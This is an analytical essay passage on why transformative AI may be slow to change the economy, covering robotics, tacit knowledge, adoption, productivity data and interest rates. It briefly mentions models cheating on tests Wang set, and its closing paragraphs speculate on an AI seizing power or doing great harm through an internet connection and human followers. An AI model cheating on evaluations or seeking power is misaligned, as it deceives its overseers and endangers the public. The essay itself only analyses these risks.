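Robotics had fallen far behind language models by 2023, and Ramani and Wang linked this to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The paradox is that it is fairly easy to get computers to do things adults find hard, such as chess, but very hard to get them to do things small children do without thinking. The usual explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it.

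"Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve" gives tying shoelaces as an example of a task that is easy for people but hard for machines. In 2024 Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot doing it. That workbench demonstration is still a long way from a robot that can tie any shoe on any squirming child, and the economy mostly needs robots that can handle such varied conditions.

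The paradox also has a more practical cause, a shortage of data. Language models could learn from the vast amount of text already online, but nobody had recorded the forces in a plumber's fingers. Robots have to collect such data by moving around, which is slow and breaks things, or learn in simulations that may not match real friction and soft materials. Wang's *2024 letter* repeats Hassabis's three conditions for problems that suit AI: a huge space of possibilities to search, a clear goal, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Robotics often meets the first two. Wang expected simulators and money to meet the third, and named dexterous robots among the breakthroughs that would almost surely come "very soon".

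Ramani and Wang thought it "highly unlikely" that growth could greatly accelerate without progress in physical work, since housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all depend on it. The models in the previous section mostly support this view for the long run. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating all cognitive work raises output by a factor of only about 1.8, even if all the freed resources move to other work. Spread over a decade, that is 6% growth a year, twice the historical rate. Without robots, AI could still bring some years of exceptionally fast growth, but not decades of explosive growth.

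Other obstacles on the list concern action more broadly. Ortega and colleagues showed how a model that learns by imitation can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. Suppose it is trained on recordings of an expert who knows which of two doors is safe and always opens that one. If the model then opens the left door at random, it infers that the left door is safe, because it treats the choice as the expert's. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, avoids this mistake because the model learns from the effects of its own actions. The obstacle should shrink as this method spreads.

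The essay also cites Murray Shanahan's view that thinking is inseparable from having a body. AI systems without bodies have now done original mathematics, so the strong form of that view is hard to maintain. A weaker form may still hold for the kinds of thinking that plumbers and nurses do.

François Chollet's complaint was about efficiency. He argued that a system with unlimited experience can do well on tests without being able to generalize. He built a test, ARC-AGI, meant to require very little prior knowledge. When o3 passed the human level on it in late 2024, Wang noticed with some amusement that optimists who had dismissed the test became fans of it, while Chollet kept reminding people that he had never said passing it would mean general intelligence.

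### Tacit knowledge

Ramani and Wang thought that much of what humans know is tacit, either unrecorded or impossible to record. They drew on several writers who were describing rather different things.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. A planner would need to know which machines are idle and which suppliers can't be trusted, and such facts are scattered among millions of people. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, was interested in skills that even the people who have them can't explain, and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dan Wang, who writes about technology and Chinese industry, calls his version of tacit knowledge "process knowledge". Someone who has never cooked will probably make a bad dinner, even with a well-equipped kitchen and an extremely detailed recipe.

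The two authors concluded from this that pure intelligence in one place has diminishing returns. They doubted a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that a model could reach superhuman performance if asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. They thought AI might have to learn on the job instead, but found it hard to imagine anyone letting it practice by running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim.

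These writers describe different problems, which need different remedies. Better records and search could gather many of Hayek's scattered facts. Polanyi's kind of knowledge is hard to put into words, but neural networks can learn from examples instead, which is how they learned to recognize faces. LeBron James, the essay's example, may be unable to explain how he plays basketball, but there are thousands of hours of video of him playing. Cooking and manufacturing take practice, so to learn them an AI needs a way to try things and see what happens.

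A record of people using the knowledge, along with the results, is therefore more important than a written account of the knowledge itself. There is little such record for running a multinational, because chief executives make few big decisions, the results take years, and nobody sees what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

The reader who disputed the computing figures agreed that tacit knowledge was common, but wondered how much of it was merely hard to find. He guessed that by 2025 a language model with a search engine might be about as useful as a panel of experts. Ramani and Wang doubted this for three reasons. Experts are too busy with their work to write everything down, some couldn't if they tried, and they may publish less once they know that an AI company will take what they publish.

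In the same exchange, they also said that AI companies were hiring more and more contractors to produce expert data in fields such as programming. That is in tension with their last reason, because experts who won't share their knowledge for free may well do so for pay.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. This fits the argument about tacit knowledge, since the models could have lacked unwritten background, as a newcomer to any office does. It doesn't establish the argument, because carelessness or poor judgment could also explain the result.

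A human newcomer would improve over a few months. In a 2025 essay on his website, *I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the absence of this kind of learning in AI models a "huge huge problem". A manager can't improve a model by giving it general feedback, and is stuck with the abilities it came with. A company can partly make up for this by learning centrally, as Waymo does when it simulates many variations on a near miss by one of its cars. But this works best for lessons that apply everywhere, and the habits of a particular office usually don't.

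### Wang's change of emphasis

By the end of 2024, models had beaten even Wang's optimistic predictions, and he had stopped listing things AI could not do. His *2024 letter*, which he wrote alone, is about how researchers decide that a model can do something. They need tests that are clear and quick to score, but such tests are always imperfect measures of what people want.

He illustrates this with a researcher whose company ultimately cares about its share price. The share price responds too slowly to guide daily experiments, so the researcher uses scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. A model trained on Wikipedia gets a perfect score but flops because it is boring, while the one trained on Reddit would have been a hit.

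Wang predicted from this that AI will achieve "every evaluation we can state" but fall short on "every capability we struggle to state". For example, he expected models to master a test of routine AI research tasks soon, but not to repeat the insight that led people to look for scaling laws. He also noted that o1 had improved enormously on mathematics and science while its scores on English exams barely moved. People often don't know what they want until they see it, whether in a novel or in the price of a house, and he called this a "Hayekian obstacle" to writing good tests.

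The theory may be too neat. Anyone who wants to show that AI lacks some ability has to describe a test for it, and the first prediction then implies that AI will pass. People can also judge things they can't define. For example, a company can train a model on thousands of readers' choices between two paragraphs without any of them explaining what good prose is. But this teaches the model what those readers like now, and a classic has to please future readers.

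Wang has since become more confident about the technology. In his 2025 letter, as Jackson Dahl describes it, he argues that it would be stranger for AI progress to slow down than to continue. In a 2026 interview with Dahl, he compared models to a "super laser" that solves whatever researchers focus it on. He changed his mind over about five years, during which he repeatedly tested models on problems he knew well enough to tell when they cheated, and the results kept contradicting his predictions.

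He still thinks that automating tasks is different from automating a job. He told Dahl that employers have struggled to measure performance since the pyramids were built, though a foreman then could at least count the rocks each worker placed. Whenever a tool takes over the part of a job that people can specify, the job shifts to what remains, such as judgment, purpose, or even being pleasant to work with. If he is right, people will keep some work however good the models become, but that work would slow growth only if it were essential.

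## Slow adoption and the economic record since 2023

In the last third of their essay in The Gradient, Ramani and Wang argue that AI might change the economy slowly even if it keeps improving. They think a technology matters only as far as institutions permit it, reward its use and reorganize around it.

### Why capable AI might spread slowly

A country can fall behind by getting a technology late, or by getting it on time and using it little. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whom Ramani and Wang cite, measured both gaps over two centuries. Poor countries gradually caught up in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. This widening gap in use explains much of the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century. If AI follows this pattern, most firms could have a chatbot long before AI raises output much.

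But Comin and Mestieri compared countries, and explosive growth would have to begin at the frontier. Ramani and Wang rely more on regulation in their argument about the frontier economy. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up over a third of American GDP, and the writers Matt Yglesias and Eli Dourado had argued that rules and complicated physical processes would limit what AI could do in all four.

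Ramani and Wang add examples of technologies that worked but people barely used. In 1954 optimists hoped nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", yet its share of the world's energy has been flat since the 1990s. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, even though engineers worked out decades ago how to replace them, at least partly. The investor Marc Andreessen, an optimist, wrote that "AI is already illegal for most of the economy".

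Aaron Scher, the reader who disputed the essay's computing figures, thought this part of the argument was probably right. But in his comment on *Interesting shallow round up of reasons*, the forum post that shared the essay, he pointed out that countries might compete to relax their rules, as some already do to attract medical tourists. The examples also involve fairly small gains, such as the one salary saved by a driverless train. A government might push harder for a technology that could double national income in a few years.

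AI can also create new friction. Ramani and Wang quote Callum Williams, who wrote in The Economist that someone opposing a new building can now produce a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which an official then has to answer. A lawyer told Williams that contracts for deals worth millions ran to 15 pages in the 1970s because retyping was such a pain. The lawyer expected that, with AI, the parties would draft clauses for a thousand unlikely cases and then argue about them for weeks.

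Even when firms adopt AI, the gain may be small. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call a technology "so-so" if it replaces workers without doing the job much better or more cheaply. Suppose a task accounts for 5% of all costs in the economy and a machine does it for 10% less. The economy gets a one-time saving of about 0.5%, even if the machine replaces every person who did the task. Ramani and Wang count fast-food kiosks as so-so technology, along with many early uses of language models, such as customer service and marketing copy. They also cite Robert Fogel's finding that railroads added little to growth because canals and roads were nearly as good.

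A technology can stop being so-so when people reorganize around it. In testimony to the Senate banking committee, Rinehart (2026) described how factories had been built around a large central engine, with belts carrying its power to the machines. Electric motors allowed a better layout, but only if owners redesigned the factory. AI in manufacturing may be following a similar path. *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), from the Technology Policy Institute, summarizes research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, who found that productivity fell at first in industrial firms that adopted AI and rose later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Because of it, disappointing early results are hard to interpret, since they could also come from a technology that will never raise productivity.

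### The human premium

Ramani and Wang's last reason for slow growth is that people may value some work because a person did it, which would apply even if machines could do everything. Here the essay links to *What would humans do in a world of super-AI?*, the unsigned Economist article from May 2023 that Ramani presumably wrote.

The article is a thought experiment about AI that is benevolent, controllable and better than people at everything, with robots to match. It suggests that people would still compete for status, watch one another play games and want a say in politics. Interest in chess has grown since a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. There would also be a "human premium" on goods and services such as care and therapy, where part of the value lies in another person spending scarce time on you. As evidence that origins matter, the article mentions that artificial diamonds sell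 for around 70% less than natural ones with the same molecular structure. (That supports a premium on scarcity or history more than one on human work, since no one makes a natural diamond.)

If people won't accept machine-made substitutes, the Baumol effect applies, and spending shifts towards human work that can't be sped up. The article concludes that measured growth could fall to zero. This is awkward for the essay's definition of transformative AI, because an economy in which machines supplied every material need almost for free, while people paid each other for company and concerts, would not count as transformed.

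Later writers have developed the idea. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, describes how Starbucks rolled back automation and hired more baristas per store after its chief executive credited handwritten notes and ceramic cups with getting customers to stay longer. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows that even a mild preference for human work can keep labor's share of income high. Machines can multiply without limit while the number of workers is capped by the population. Once the marginal value of machine-made goods falls by more than half each time their quantity doubles, their total value (quantity times marginal value) shrinks as they become more plentiful. The argument depends on people being able to tell human work from machine work, which the 2023 article assumed.

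### Driverless cars and radiologists

Ramani and Wang gave two examples of failed predictions. One was a famous remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The other came from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which collected 31 predictions about self-driving made by industry insiders since 1960. All 27 that had come due were wrong. Ramani and Wang blamed the "long tail", the many rare situations that the training data don't cover.

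Driverless cars now work in several cities. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, and by its own analysis its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The failed predictions were therefore a good reason to distrust forecast dates, but not to think the problem might be intractable.

The cars still have problems, however. Waymo has issued several software recalls, and in November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways.

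Waymo provides half a million rides a week. That is about 26 million a year, or one for every 13 Americans. It began as a Google project in 2009 and has taken 17 years to reach this scale. This fits Ramani and Wang's account of diffusion better than their account of what AI can't do.

Hinton said in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". Within a year, models beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet by 2025, when Deena Mousa reviewed the evidence, both demand for radiologists and their pay had reached record highs. Hospitals use AI to help read scans, but the systems rarely work alone, because scans vary more in practice than in tests and because somebody has to be liable for mistakes.

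Faster reading of scans can also lead doctors to order more of them. If AI cut the time per scan by a third and doctors ordered 50% more scans, radiologists would work the same number of hours but read 50% more scans per hour. A healthy job market for radiologists is therefore compatible with a large rise in productivity. Ramani and Wang use rising employment in radiology and investment services as evidence that AI has had little effect, but it shows only that AI hasn't replaced the workers.

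### What "exposure" measures

In 2023 economists at OpenAI and their co-authors estimated that about 19% of American workers had at least half of their tasks "exposed" to GPT-4 and the applications people might build on it. Ramani and Wang disagreed with readers who thought this would change everything. They pointed out that, by the same estimate, over 80% of workers would have less than half of their tasks affected, which they called "hardly close to full automation".

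Their arithmetic is right, but the statistic doesn't show how exposed the other workers' tasks are. Workers with 49% of their tasks exposed and workers with none both fall below the threshold. A task counts as exposed if AI could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. The person may still do the remaining work, and the employer may never buy the software.

The 19% figure is compatible with a wide range of productivity gains, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose those workers spend exactly half their time on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. They save a quarter of their hours, which is just under 5% of all hours worked, and output per hour rises by about 5%. If the other 81% spend an average of a quarter of their time on exposed tasks, and AI halves that too, the total saving is 15% of hours and output per hour rises by about 17%. Spread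 over a decade, that is 1.6% a year, enough to double the recent rate of productivity growth but far from explosive. That gain would require every worker to use the tools and every saved hour to go to equally useful work.

The estimate describes GPT-4, and models have improved a lot since, so exposure today must be higher. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on actual use for the Federal Reserve in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, completing most of the analysis in June. They found that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Effects on the job market so far look small and mixed. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Audoly, Guerin and Topa of the New York Fed also found little sign that employers were advertising fewer jobs in exposed occupations. These findings, three years after the essay, are roughly what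 Ramani and Wang would have predicted.

### Growth and productivity

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) puts average productivity growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. Productivity is therefore growing faster than its average since 2007, but no faster than its average in the six decades before.

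People disagree about how much of the improvement in productivity comes from AI. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported the view that the economy was moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. That is plausible, since most firms still use AI so little.

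By the government's revised estimate, U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 3% that no frontier economy has sustained, which is a long-run trend in growth per person. The 4.3% is how much GDP would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace of about 1.1% in three months, and quarterly growth varies a lot. It also includes population growth, which may be adding less than usual at the moment. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, said that the American labor force had barely grown over the previous year.

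Part of the growth comes from building data centers. This spending raises GDP whether or not the centers turn out to be useful, but it raises productivity only if the finished centers let people produce more per hour. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the build-out will average 3.63% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railroads took. Investment adds to growth only while it is increasing, so if spending stayed at that level every year, it would directly add nothing further to the growth rate.

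Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the build-out had so far added about 0.3% to GDP. The figure is low because most of the equipment is imported. Including the boom in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more, raises it to 0.6%. These are one-off increases in the size of the economy, not additions to its yearly growth, and they could reverse if the boom ended. The estimate excludes productivity, which Furman believes AI has begun to raise a little, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

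### Anthropic's scenarios and Coyle's criticism

In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. The middle rate would break the historical record if it lasted. At 15.4%, about half the usual threshold for explosive growth, the economy would double in just under five years. Average wages rise in all three scenarios, but Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* (2026) reports that knowledge workers' wages are flat in the middle one and more than 10% lower by 2030 in the extreme one. Unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches 12%.

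The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle (2026), in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, objects that such studies look only at supply, calculating how much more AI would let people produce and rarely addressing what anyone would want it for. She imagines a scribe in 1450 who sees a printing press and predicts that printing will drive the economy. Printing did change the world, but it now makes up 0.5% of British GDP, and electricity generation about 2%. The labor needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours in the mid-nineteenth century to under half a second by the late twentieth, and cheap light then stopped contributing to growth. Coyle expects AI to follow the same pattern, with value shifting to trust and human relationships.

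This is the human premium argument again, with better historical evidence. It is a strong argument that AI companies won't remain a large part of the economy forever, but a much weaker one against a decade of very fast growth, because collapsing prices raise real incomes while they fall, and AI could make many things cheap at once. Coyle also understates the extreme scenario by comparing it to China's rise, since China grew by about 10% a year in its best decades, mostly by catching up with richer countries.

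### What interest rates can tell us

Ramani and Wang's last piece of evidence comes from financial markets. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they expected it to make them rich or to kill them. In either case, people would have less reason to save, and with less saving, borrowers would have to pay higher rates.

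The usual formula for the real interest rate is r = ρ + θg, where ρ is how much people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about 5 points to ρ. Even if investors saw only a one-in-ten chance of 30% growth in some year, the real rate for that year would rise by more than two points.

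Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates over 10, 30 and 50 years were low, and Ramani and Wang concluded that "markets agree" with them. Real rates have since risen somewhat, with ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielding about 1.5% in mid-2023 and a little under 2% at the end of 2025. That rise is small compared with the ones in the formula, and it has more ordinary explanations that don't require anyone to expect explosive growth. Brainard (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* that the AI sector's demand for capital raises financing costs for everyone else. Furman adds that the boom has increased demand in an economy already at full employment, so the Federal Reserve has to keep rates higher to control inflation. Government borrowing can also push rates up.

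The five largest American technology firms nevertheless spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if the firms anticipate a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Such a large boom in one sector is compatible with ordinary growth elsewhere, and so with modest interest rates.

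Low interest rates are decent evidence that most investors don't expect a transformation soon, but weaker evidence that it won't happen. Someone who expects AI to create great wealth can buy technology shares instead of betting against bonds, and someone who expects extinction has little reason to make a bet that pays out afterwards.

### Slow adoption and catastrophe

Ramani and Wang conclude that an AI threatening human survival "must clear the same difficult hurdles an economic transformation must". If they are right, the reasons to doubt that AI will transform the economy are also reasons to worry less about extinction.

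Scher replied that the social hurdles matter for human well-being, and matter by definition if transformative AI means AI with a large economic effect. But he argued that they don't matter for outcomes such as bioterrorism, which doesn't require economic growth first. He pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, makes a similar argument about slow adoption and still thinks catastrophe is likely soon.

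Scher conceded, however, that an AI able to threaten everyone could probably also transform the economy, so any real hurdle to building such a system would delay the danger as well. He added that he could easily change his mind with more thought. Wang's first reply, posted the same day, addressed computing, human feedback and overlapping hurdles but not Scher's objection.

The concession applies much better to the technical hurdles than to the social ones. If AI can't handle physical objects or learn on the job, it is less useful to an employer and also less able to seize power without human help. Licensing boards, planning rules and customers who prefer a human barista, by contrast, hold back only those who need permission or paying customers. Slow adoption might still provide some protection by keeping AI out of power grids and armies for longer, but an AI could do great harm with little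 more than an internet connection and a few people willing to follow its instructions.
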